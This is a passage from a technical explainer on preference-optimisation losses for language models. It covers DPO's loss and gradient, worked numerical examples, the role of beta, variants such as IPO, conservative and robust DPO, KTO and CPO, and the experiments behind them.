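| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Unlike the push from SLiC's hinge loss, DPO's fades gradually and never quite reaches zero.

"Ranked wrongly" refers to the implicit rewards, not to which response the policy is more likely to write. All pairs start with a weight of 0.5, because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model and every implicit reward is zero. Suppose the preferred response starts at a log-probability of −50 and the dispreferred one at −42, and training moves them to −48 and −45. The margin relative to the reference model is now 5, so the pair counts as correctly ranked, although the dispreferred response is still about 20 times as likely as the preferred one.

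A bad label can also cause a large weight. If an annotator picked the worse response by mistake, and training on similar pairs has taught the model the opposite preference, the mislabelled pair will have a large weight for as long as the disagreement lasts.

### The training loop

Ideally, the developer samples two responses to each prompt from the SFT model, asks people to choose between them, and uses the same SFT model as the reference model. In practice, many developers reuse public preference data, and the model that wrote the responses may not be available. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend making a reference model by SFT on the preferred responses in the data. This makes those responses more typical of the reference model. Training then runs as follows:

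```
reference = frozen copy of the SFT model
policy    = trainable copy of the SFT model

for each pair (x, y_pref, y_disp) in the data:
    ref_pref = log-probability of y_pref under reference
    ref_disp = log-probability of y_disp under reference
    store ref_pref and ref_disp

for each batch of pairs:
    for each pair in the batch:
        pol_pref = log-probability of y_pref under policy
        pol_disp = log-probability of y_disp under policy
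        margin   = (pol_pref - ref_pref) - (pol_disp - ref_disp)
        loss     = -log(sigmoid(beta * margin))
    average the losses over the batch
    update the policy's weights to reduce the average
```

The loop generates no text. The reference model never changes, so the software can compute its log-probabilities once and then remove the model from memory. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* that this roughly halves peak memory use. By default, Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of one millionth, which they reached gradually over the first 150 steps. For summarisation they used a beta of 0.5.

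### A worked example

Suppose beta is 0.1 and the reference model gives the preferred response in a pair a log-probability of −42 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and the dispreferred one −47. The policy starts with the same values, so the margin is zero, the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693 and the weight is 0.5. The preferred response is already more likely than the dispreferred one, but this does not lower the DPO loss.

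Some steps later, the policy gives the responses log-probabilities of −40 and −50. The preferred response has gained 2 nats and the dispreferred one has lost 3, so the margin is 5. Multiplying by beta gives u = 0.5. Under the policy's implicit rewards, the probability that an annotator would choose the preferred response is now σ(0.5) = 0.622. The loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474, and the weight is 1 − 0.622 = 0.378.

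Suppose instead that training had moved the two responses to −45 and −55.

| | Start | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of preferred response | −42 | −40 | −45 |
| Log-probability of dispreferred response | −47 | −50 | −55 |
| Implicit reward of preferred response | 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Implicit reward of dispreferred response | 0 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Margin | 0 | 5 | 5 |
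| Loss | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| Weight | 0.500 | 0.378 | 0.378 |

The loss and weight depend only on the gap, so they are the same for both outcomes. But the preferred response became about seven times as likely in the first outcome, while in the second its probability fell to a twentieth of its starting value. In practice the preferred response's probability often falls, for reasons a later section explains.

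### What beta does

Beta sets the strength of the KL penalty in DPO, and in the loss it converts a margin in nats into a predicted preference. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes beta as the inverse temperature of a classifier that predicts which response wins. A smaller beta requires a wider margin for the same prediction.

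Suppose many annotators judge the same pair and 90% choose the same response. The loss is then lowest when σ(β × margin) = 0.9, which requires β × margin to be 2.197. The margin is therefore 4.4 nats when β is 0.5, 22 nats when β is 0.1, and 220 nats when β is 0.01. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model because the loss is lowest at a smaller margin.

This is consistent with the gradient, even though the gradient has beta as a factor and so starts larger when beta is larger. A larger beta also makes the weight fall sooner as the margin grows. At a margin of 22 nats, the weight is 0.1 with a beta of 0.1, but 0.45 with a beta of 0.01, which is still close to its starting value. Rafailov and colleagues also trained with RMSprop, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its recent typical size, which largely cancels the factor of beta.

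In most datasets each pair has only one label, and the loss on a single pair keeps falling as its margin grows. As a result, only other pairs with conflicting labels or the end of training limit the margin. A later section covers losses with a fixed target for the margin.

To measure the effect of beta, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of beta. GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. As beta fell and the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Runs with a small beta often did best after a quarter of the training data, then got worse while the KL divergence continued to rise. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference model and got worse almost immediately.

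The usual training statistics were poor predictors of this. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured how often the implicit rewards ranked pairs correctly, and found little or no relation between this accuracy and the DPO models' win rates. The loss did not predict win rates any better. A developer choosing beta or a stopping point therefore has to generate responses and judge them.

Ordinary DPO uses the same beta for every pair throughout training, whereas Lee and colleagues adjust it for each pair. Their method estimates how far apart the likelihoods of the two responses would be under policies trained with a slightly smaller and a slightly larger beta. If the gap consistently grows or shrinks as beta increases, the method uses whichever of the two values gives the larger gap. The estimates need no extra training, because a weighted combination of the policy's and the reference model's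 logits approximates a policy trained with another beta.

This raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 40.3% to 46.4% when training started from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model as the judge, and these figures include its correction for length. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, both methods scored 8.0 out of 10. Lee and colleagues followed the set-up of an earlier paper and took DPO's scores from it instead of training DPO themselves, so small differences in training may account for some of the gain.

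### Logits as a Q-function

The derivation treats a whole response as one action that earns one reward, but a language model chooses one token at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same DPO loss with each token as an action. The state s is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and choosing a token a adds it to the end of that text to give the next state s′.

In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the total future reward for taking an action in a state and acting optimally from then on. Here the total also includes the penalty for leaving the reference model. Writing Q*(s, a) for this function, the best policy under a KL penalty is

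π*(a | s) = exp( (Q*(s, a) − V*(s)) / β )

V*(s) = β log Σ_a exp( Q*(s, a) / β )

V*(s) is the value of state s, meaning the future reward expected from it under the best policy. The policy is a softmax with Q*(s, a)/β as the logit of token a. If β is 0.1 and one token's Q-value is 0.1 higher than another's, its logit is one higher. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues work back from the logits to the Q-function and conclude that the logits of any language model are the optimal Q-function for some reward. Preference training changes the logits so that this reward fits the annotators' choices.

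For the reward at a single token, the formula gives

β log( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

The left side is the implicit reward of one token, which measures how much that token raises or lowers the value of the state. Suppose a summary is accurate so far and its state has a value of 0.4. The next token begins a false salary figure, and the value drops to 0.1. This token has an implicit reward of −0.3, even if the annotator's reward arrives only at the end of the response.

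Summing the formula over a whole response cancels the value of every intermediate state. The value at the end is zero. The value at the start depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between the two responses, just as Z(x) did. The result is the same DPO loss. Adding a constant to every logit in a state changes the Q-values but not the policy, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove that the resulting rewards all imply the same preferences.

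They also prove that, in this setting, DPO can represent any reward for individual tokens, up to changes that leave the preferences the same. This doesn't guarantee that it learns the right one, because the loss depends only on the total for each response. In the worked example, the dispreferred response has an implicit reward of −0.3. If it has 30 tokens, each could have −0.01, or one wrong token could have the whole −0.3, and the loss for that pair would be the same. If both responses begin with the same words, the gradients for those words cancel, so DPO trains only on the tokens from the first difference onwards. It pushes all of those tokens up in the better response and down in the worse one, with the same weight. Credit for particular tokens therefore has to come from patterns across many pairs.

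Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues offer one example as evidence that this happens. They had a DPO model with 2.8 billion parameters score two summaries of a post about a job offer. One summary was correct, and in the other they had changed the offer from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. The model's implicit rewards for the two summaries differed mainly at the altered words. They describe the result as qualitative and call for larger studies.

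*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) compares DPO with a variant and gives a less favourable example. DPO gave lower rewards to several wrong tokens, but its rewards were nearly uniform across the rest and missed finer differences between the two responses. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracks which tokens have the largest implicit rewards during training. The ranking of tokens gradually approached its final order, but the top 20% at earlier stages had limited overlap with the final top 20%. The formula gives every token a score, but there is little evidence that these scores identify the words responsible for a preference.

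Under the token-level reading, a DPO model's logits are Q-values, so searching for its most probable response amounts to searching for the response with the highest reward after subtracting the KL penalty. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tested this by using beam search to generate summaries of 256 Reddit posts. Keeping five partial responses at a time raised the win rate by 10–15% over keeping one. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, as one would expect if the search had begun to exploit errors in the implicit reward.

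### The original experiments

In the first of their DPO tests, published in 2023, Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the opening words of film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to form six preference pairs from each set of four. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier. That version used no learned reward model whose errors could explain the result, so PPO was worse at optimising the objective itself in this experiment.

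The second task was summarising Reddit posts with GPT-J, a model of six billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the summaries with ones written by people. The results depended on the sampling temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of zero, which amounts to greedy search, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO won 57%, PPO's best result at any temperature. At high temperatures PPO's performance could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's changed much less. SFT on the preferred summaries did not significantly improve on the starting model.

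Rafailov and colleagues also asked 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects, to compare summaries from DPO and PPO. The volunteers preferred the DPO summaries in 58% of 272 judgements. If those judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 52% to 64%. Most of the comparisons had two judges, so the interval is somewhat wider.

The volunteers also provided a check on GPT-4. When its instructions asked for a concise summary, GPT-4 preferred DPO in 54% of the same comparisons. With simpler instructions without this request, it preferred DPO in only 47%, which would make PPO the winner. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise version for their main results because it was generally closer to the human judgements. With these instructions, GPT-4 agreed with the volunteers 67% of the time, about as often as the volunteers agreed with each other (65%).

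They then tested the two summarisation models on news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, which neither had seen in preference training. GPT-4 again judged the models' summaries against the dataset's own. DPO won 36% of comparisons and PPO 26%, so DPO kept its lead on the new kind of text.

In the dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. DPO's replies beat the preferred replies in the dataset, and did about as well as sampling 128 replies from the SFT model and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. They had no useful comparison with PPO, because the only PPO model they tried on this task did no better than the base Pythia model, so they used the best of 128 replies as a rough substitute.

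One sample from this experiment shows errors in both the data and the judging. When asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model answered nine, then described a made-up "arithmetic-prefix method". The dataset's preferred reply was "11", which GPT-4 chose and described as accurate.

The largest model in these experiments had six billion parameters, and most of the responses were short. The experiments did not show whether DPO would still outperform other methods on much larger models, or on long tasks such as writing code and solving mathematical problems. They also provided little evidence of how it would behave on prompts unlike those in training, because only the test on news articles used such prompts. Rafailov and colleagues barely tuned beta outside the sentiment task, so they may have underestimated what DPO could achieve. They noticed a slight decline in quality late in the dialogue training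 and asked whether it was a form of over-optimisation. The study with seven values of beta later found such declines in many runs.

According to Lambert, other developers did not find data and settings that made DPO work well until about the autumn of 2023. The method then spread through openly released models, beginning with Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2. In 2025, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 applied it to long reasoning traces, which the original experiments had not covered.

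## Changing the target margin and the kind of label

Most preference datasets have one label for each pair of responses, so the labels for a pair never disagree. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty behind DPO loses its effect in this situation. If one response always beats another, the Bradley-Terry model can fit the labels only with an infinite difference in reward. This difference outweighs the penalty however large beta is, so the best policy gives the losing response a probability of zero.

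The true preference may be much weaker than the labels suggest. Suppose 80% of people would prefer response A to response B. If three people label the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three choose A, in which case DPO's optimum gives B zero probability. With a single label, the optimum always gives one of the two responses zero probability.

RLHF and DPO have the same optimum in theory. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO lacks this safeguard because it has no separate reward model. Several variants keep DPO's reference model but change either the margin that minimises the loss or the kind of label the loss needs.

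### IPO's fixed target

Azar and colleagues start from a general objective that they call Ψ-PO (Ψ is the Greek letter psi):

maximise E[ Ψ( P(y beats y′) ) ] − τ KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from whatever source produced the data, and τ (tau) has the role of beta. Ψ can be any function that never decreases. If Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)) and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO. This Ψ has no upper limit. It increases by 0.405 when a response's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and by 2.312 when the chance rises from 0.99 to 0.999.

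Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses Ψ(q) = q. The same two improvements now add 0.1 and 0.009, and the total can never exceed one, so the KL penalty always matters. IPO also does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. For one pair, its loss is

loss = ( margin − 1/(2τ) )²

The margin is measured relative to the reference model, as in DPO. The target is 1/(2τ), which is 5 nats when τ is 0.1 and half a nat when τ is 1. The factor of two arises because Azar and colleagues count each pair in both orders, with a target of 1/τ in the order the annotator chose and zero in the reverse order. One margin cannot meet both targets, and the squared error is smallest halfway between them.

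The size of the gradient is proportional to the margin's distance from the target. Training widens the margin when it is below 5 nats and narrows it when it is above. SLiC's hinge loss, by contrast, has no effect on a pair once the gap is wide enough.

Azar and colleagues tested IPO without a language model, on policies that choose among three responses. In one test, the data contained three judgements: A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. At every value of τ they tried, DPO converged to a policy that always chose A. IPO's policy stayed closer to the reference model as τ rose. With a uniform reference model and a τ of 1, the IPO loss for these judgements is lowest when the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

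IPO limits the margin but not the probability of either response. With a τ of 0.1, both outcomes in the worked example for DPO have an IPO loss of zero, although the preferred response became less likely in one of them. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this objection and adds that real data rarely contain enough comparisons to determine a single best policy, a problem DPO shares. Azar and colleagues' proof that the optimum is unique assumes that the data source can produce every response the reference model can.

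The source of the data also affects IPO through the reward, because a response's reward in the IPO objective is its average chance of beating responses from that source. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses the formula for IPO's best policy to separate this effect from the reference model's effect.

### Allowing for wrong labels

Some labels are wrong. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies in which 20–40% of preferences from both human and model annotators were incorrect or ambiguous. It also cites a result in which a 10% increase in this noise reduced DPO's win rate by 30%.

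Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's developers, proposed a variant called conservative DPO in 2023. It assumes that each label is wrong with probability ε (epsilon). Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, describe its loss as a weighted sum of two DPO losses, one for the recorded label and one for the opposite label. If u is again the difference between the two implicit rewards, the loss is

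loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(u) − ε log σ(−u) = −log σ(u) + εu

In the second form, conservative DPO adds a penalty proportional to u to DPO's loss. This changes the weight in the gradient from σ(−u) to σ(−u) − ε. The weight reaches zero when the predicted preference σ(u) is 1 − ε, and beyond that point training narrows the margin. With an ε of 0.1, the optimum is at u = 2.197, which corresponds to about 22 nats when beta is 0.1. DPO has the same optimum when 90% of annotators agree, so conservative DPO in effect treats a single label as if 90% of annotators had agreed on it.

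*Marco-o1 v2* (2025) says this loss gives more weight to correct preferences and less to incorrect ones. However, the formula subtracts the same ε from the weight of every pair. The loss limits how far a wrong label can push the policy, but it does not distinguish wrong labels from correct ones.

Chowdhury and colleagues object that conservative DPO is biased, because averaging its loss over random label errors does not give the DPO loss for the correct labels. Their alternative, robust DPO, subtracts the loss for the opposite label and rescales the result:

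loss = [ −(1 − ε) log σ(u) + ε log σ(−u) ] / (1 − 2ε) = −log σ(u) − εu / (1 − 2ε)

This method changes DPO in the opposite direction to conservative DPO. With an ε of 0.1, it adds 0.125 to every pair's weight, whereas conservative DPO subtracts 0.1. It strengthens the effect of every label to make up for wrong labels, which cancel some of the effect of correct ones. This works on average over many labels. But on a pair with one label, the weight never falls below 0.125 and the loss has no lower limit, which is the same problem that unconstrained gradient ascent has.

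The table shows the margin, in nats, that minimizes each loss for a single pair with many labels. Beta, τ and ε are all 0.1.

| Share of labels that prefer A | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 10.5 | 19.5 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 15.2 | No limit | 4.0 |
| 100% | No limit | 22.0 | No limit | 5.0 |

Robust DPO puts no limit on the margin at 90% agreement because it treats all disagreement as error. This is wrong if annotators disagree because their tastes differ.

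Chowdhury and colleagues prove that label errors multiply their bound on the policy's error by 1 / (1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 if 10% of labels are wrong and 5 if 40% are. The proof covers only policies whose logits are a linear function of fixed features, and it assumes that ε is known. In practice, they tune ε by cross-validation. When they added errors to preference data for film reviews and to Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, robust DPO outperformed both DPO and conservative DPO.

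*C2-DPO* (2025) relates IPO to conservative DPO by treating each method as a classifier with soft labels, which split the probability between the two responses. Conservative DPO's label gives the preferred response a probability of 1 − ε. IPO's label gives it σ(1/2), or 0.622, which is much closer to an even split than the 0.9 that conservative DPO gives when ε is 0.1. On this view, the soft label keeps IPO's target margin finite, because even a squared loss would have an infinite target margin with a label that gave the preferred response a probability of 1.

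None of these losses corrects systematic labeling errors, such as a habit of choosing the longer response. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the policy to match a reward model's scores instead of the labels. The method performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data.

### Different targets for different pairs

A single target treats a small difference in style the same as the difference between a polite answer and an abusive one. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use a separate offset Δ for each pair:

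loss = −log σ( u − Δ )

Δ = α log( score(y⁺) − score(y⁻) )

The scores come from people or a classifier, and α sets the strength of the offset. An α of zero gives ordinary DPO. With an α of 1, a pair whose scores differ by g starts with a weight of g / (1 + g), compared with DPO's 0.5. On a seven-point scale, the starting weight is 0.5 for a difference of one point and 0.857 for a difference of six. If the scores differ by 0.05, the offset is negative and the starting weight is 0.048, so the pair has almost no effect on training.

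The offset only changes how wide the margin must become before the weight fades. It does not limit the margin, because the loss still falls towards zero as u grows. DPO with an offset therefore doesn't solve the problem of unanimous labels.

Amini and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, which they scored with a sentiment classifier. The scores of two reviews with the same sentiment differed by less than 0.5, so much of the offset method's effect came from giving near ties less weight. They ran both methods with a range of betas and selected the runs that no other run beat on both reward and KL divergence. All of the selected runs used the offset method when trained on 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, as did 66% of those trained on 7,500.

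A second experiment trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to continue toxic prompts without toxicity. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely changed toxicity, while the offset method cut it nearly in half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came closer to the offset method, whose share of the best runs fell to 57%.

The results for summarisation were weaker. Amini and colleagues compared the two methods directly on 100 Reddit posts at five sampling temperatures. The offset method won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. With only 100 posts, chance could explain every result except the 62%. The method also needs scores, which many preference datasets lack.

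Other methods set the offset without human scores. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) adjusts it during training according to the policy's current margin. This resembles label smoothing with a larger ε for pairs that the policy barely separates. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) uses a larger offset when the reference model gives both responses low probabilities. That offset depends on the reciprocals of the probabilities, which are enormous for whole responses. The simplest version of the method uses one constant for all pairs instead.

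Lee and colleagues' ε-DPO changes beta for each pair instead. Epsilon is the size of the change in beta and is unrelated to label errors.

### KTO and single responses

A chat product with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collects judgements of single responses, not comparisons between responses. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) developed a loss for such data. They had found that a simplified PPO, trained on stored responses with a reward of +1 for preferred ones and −1 for dispreferred ones, matched DPO on all but the largest of seven models. This suggested that labelling each response as good or bad might be enough.

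KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Sensitivity diminishes further from that point, and most people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. KTO replaces their value function with a logistic curve, which is easier to optimise:

value of a good response = λ_D σ( β(r − z₀) )

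value of a bad response = λ_U σ( β(z₀ − r) )

Here r is log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), the implicit reward before multiplication by beta. The reference point is z₀, and the coefficients λ_D and λ_U weight good (desirable) and bad (undesirable) responses. The loss is the coefficient minus the value. If beta is 0.1, both coefficients are 1 and z₀ is 2, a good response with r = 2 has a value of 0.5. Raising r to 22 increases the value to 0.881.

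In theory, z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Estimating it properly would require sampling from the policy, which is slow. KTO instead matches each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averages r over these mismatched pairs, and sets the average to zero if it is negative. This estimate is biased, but it serves the same purpose. If training makes all text more likely, including text that doesn't answer the prompt, z₀ rises along with r and the value of good responses does not increase. Training treats z₀ as constant when computing the gradient.

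KTO's gradient is largest when r equals z₀ and shrinks in both directions. With a beta of 0.1, it falls to 42% of its maximum at a distance of 20 nats and to under 3% at 50 nats. DPO's weight, by contrast, approaches its maximum for pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong. KTO's small gradient far from z₀ helps when a label is mistaken, because the example barely changes the policy, but it also keeps the policy from learning examples that are correctly labelled but hard. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest a smaller beta and more passes through the data.

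The two methods also differ when labels conflict. Suppose 60% of labels prefer A to B, beta is 0.1, and the reference model makes B 8 nats more likely than A. DPO's optimal margin is 4.1 nats, which reduces the gap to 3.9 nats, so the best policy still makes B about 50 times as likely as A. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that KTO's best policy always produces A if the two coefficients are equal, and they consider this an advantage. But it also means a 60% majority is enough to override the reference model completely, and Azar and colleagues criticise DPO for doing the same when labels are unanimous.

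#### Unbalanced data

Feedback often contains many more bad responses than good ones, or the reverse. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing λ_D and λ_U so that λ_D times the number of good responses is 1 to 1.5 times λ_U times the number of bad ones. With one good response for every ten bad ones, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. They suggest giving the bad responses more total weight for tasks such as preventing toxicity, where avoiding harm matters more.

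A Llama model with seven billion parameters trained with KTO outperformed one trained with DPO on the complete pairs, even when up to 90% of the good responses were discarded from the KTO data.

#### Results

The main comparison used four Pythia models and three Llama models, with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained them on three public preference datasets and split each pair into one good and one bad response for KTO. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with the SFT target responses. KTO and DPO performed about equally when both followed SFT. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on the Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The models trained with DPO but without SFT tended to ramble and invent whole conversations. Developers usually run SFT first, so the comparison after SFT is fairer.

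KTO had a clearer lead over DPO when both methods were used to train an SFT version of Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, on the UltraFeedback dataset. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the SFT model scored 39.0, DPO scored 40.0 and KTO scored 53.5. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, DPO scored 44.1 and KTO scored 52.6. The two methods scored within a point of each other on tests of general knowledge and programming. KTO was sensitive to its coefficients, and raising λ_D from 1 to 2 reduced its GSM8K score to 43.0.

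In the same experiment, replacing the logistic curve with one shaped like DPO's loss lowered the GSM8K score by 11.0 points, and removing z₀ lowered it by 4.0. These results are better evidence for the shape of KTO's loss than the psychology is, because Kahneman and Tversky studied gambles for money, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say that people almost certainly judge text differently.

Even when pairs are split, KTO still trains on both responses to each prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues removed this possible advantage by training Mistral 7B with KTO on only one response per prompt, which reduced the data by 72%. This version beat the SFT targets in 63.1% of comparisons, compared with 65.2% for KTO with all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The 90% confidence intervals of about 3.7 points overlap, so the result shows that KTO can match DPO with unpaired data, but not that it is better.

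Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for data already labelled good or bad, especially if the labels are unbalanced. They expect DPO to work better for preference pairs with little noise and few contradictions. Later researchers have used KTO for narrower purposes. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, builds on it to improve the factual accuracy of reasoning models.

### Two general frameworks

Ψ-PO classifies methods by how they turn the probability of winning into a reward. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, work directly with the loss. Their framework, GPO, has the same general form as Razin and colleagues' loss, with beta written separately:

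loss = f( β × margin )

where f is convex and decreases at zero. Writing v for β × margin, DPO uses log(1 + exp(−v)), IPO uses (v − 1)², and SLiC uses the hinge max(0, 1 − v). Each of these is a standard loss for training a classifier to choose between two categories.

The losses can then be ordered by how they change as the margin grows. Robust DPO's loss falls without limit. DPO's loss levels off towards zero, and the hinge loss reaches zero and stays there. The losses of conservative DPO and IPO rise again once the margin passes its target, so they limit the margin most strongly. An offset shifts DPO's curve sideways without changing its shape.

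Tang and colleagues also approximate f near the start of training by a linear term plus a squared term. The linear term widens the margin, and the squared term penalises that widening. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, compares these terms to the reward and the KL penalty in RLHF. At the same beta, the squared term is twice as strong relative to the linear term for IPO as for DPO. But the squared term measures change only on the stored pairs, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF covers responses the current policy generates, so a policy can keep the squared term small even when its KL penalty would be large.

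In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the losses gave similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference model, but the best beta differed between losses. Much of the apparent difference between two losses may therefore come from comparing them at the same beta.

Raheja and Pochhi (2026) claim a broader unification in their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. It presents DPO, IPO, KTO, the reinforcement learning method GRPO, and two methods without a reference model, SimPO and ORPO, as special cases of Ψ-PO. The original papers do not support this. The formula the survey attributes to Azar and colleagues is a convex function of the margin, which is GPO's form. In Ψ-PO, the function Ψ applies to the probability of winning, and the KL penalty is a separate term.

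The survey gives explicit functions only for DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF. SLiC-HF fits only in part, because the original method has an extra SFT term and its hinge does not use a reference model. KTO does not fit at all, because its loss applies to single responses and uses a logistic curve that levels off at both ends and so is not convex.

Following GPO, the survey writes IPO's target as β × margin = 1, which gives a margin of 10 nats when β is 0.1. Azar and colleagues' target is 5 nats when τ is 0.1, so a developer who uses one paper's setting in the other's formula would double or halve the margin. The survey also attributes the asymmetry of KTO's losses to loss aversion, but KTO's default coefficients are equal, and the recommended range gives good responses at least as much total weight as bad ones. The survey says that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum. Azar and colleagues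 make the stronger criticism that, with unanimous labels, the constraint has no effect even at the optimum.

### Labels, targets and costs

The table compares the variants. "Target" means the margin at which the loss for one labelled example is lowest.

| Method | Label | Target | Extra hyperparameter | Gain | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Pair | 1/(2τ), or 5 nats at τ = 0.1 | None; τ replaces beta | Finite margin even when labels agree | Narrows margins that exceed the target; original tests used no language models |
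| Conservative DPO | Pair | log((1 − ε)/ε)/β, or 22 nats at ε = β = 0.1 | ε, the assumed error rate | Limits the effect of any one label | Cannot tell correct labels from wrong ones |
| Robust DPO | Pair | No limit | ε, the assumed error rate | Corrects for random errors on average | No lower limit on the loss for a single label |
| DPO with an offset | Pair with scores | No limit; weight fades later for large score differences | α and the scaling function | Less effort spent on near ties | Needs scores for each response |
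| ε-DPO | Pair | No limit; beta differs between pairs | Size of the change in beta | Adapts the restraint without extra labels | Does not stop the margin growing |
| KTO | Single response, good or bad | No limit; gradient fades in both directions | λ_D and λ_U | Uses unpaired and unbalanced feedback | May never learn difficult examples; sensitive to its coefficients |

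## Losses without a reference model, and how the variants compare

The variants above, including IPO and KTO, all compare the policy with a frozen reference model. Earlier ranking losses such as RRHF did not use one, and in 2024 several research groups returned to losses that use only the policy's own probabilities.

### What the reference model costs and protects

A second copy of a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 to 140 GB of memory, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). It also adds computation, because DPO runs both models on both responses in each pair, which takes four forward passes instead of two. Only the policy needs a backward pass to compute gradients, and a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Removing the reference model therefore reduces the computation per pair by about a quarter, from the equivalent of eight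 forward passes to six.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that training an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight GPUs took about 20% less time without the reference model, and peak memory per GPU fell by about 10%. The memory saving was small because a frozen model takes up memory only for its weights, while the policy also needs memory for its gradients and optimiser state. DPO can match this memory use by computing the reference model's log-probabilities in advance, and the only extra computation is then one pass over the data.

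The reference model gives DPO a baseline for each response. A good response may have a low probability because it is long or contains an unusual name, and subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes much of that effect. Suppose that at the start of training, the preferred response has a log-probability of −50 nats and the dispreferred one −42. DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 at this point. With a beta of 0.1, the same loss without a reference model gives this pair a weight of 0.69, but gives a pair with a preferred response at −42 and a dispreferred one at −47 only 0.38. It therefore gives more weight to pairs whose preferred response is improbable relative to the dispreferred one, even if the cause is length or an unusual name.

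The reference model also represents the behaviour that training should preserve. Removing it from the loss is equivalent to replacing it with a uniform distribution over all N possible responses, because the uniform log-probabilities cancel. The KL penalty in the objective behind DPO then becomes

KL(π ‖ uniform) = log N − H(π)

where H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. This penalty discourages the policy from concentrating on a few responses, but it treats fluent text and gibberish alike.

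In tests on a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, Meng and colleagues found that a smaller beta could improve results even though it increased the KL divergence from the reference model. They suspect that staying close to the reference model doesn't help when that model is weak.

### CPO

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues introduced contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) for machine translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024). As *InPars+* (2025) explains, CPO addresses two limits of SFT. A model that copies human translations can only be as good as those translations, and SFT has no way to teach it to reject their errors. CPO therefore collects three translations of each text: a human one, one from a stronger model such as GPT-4, and one from the model in training. An automatic metric determines which are preferred and dispreferred, so a human translation can be the dispreferred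 one. The loss is

loss = −log σ( β log π(y⁺ | x) − β log π(y⁻ | x) ) − λ log π(y⁺ | x)

The first term is the DPO loss without the reference model. The second is the SFT loss on the preferred response, weighted by λ. It partly replaces the reference model by keeping good text likely.

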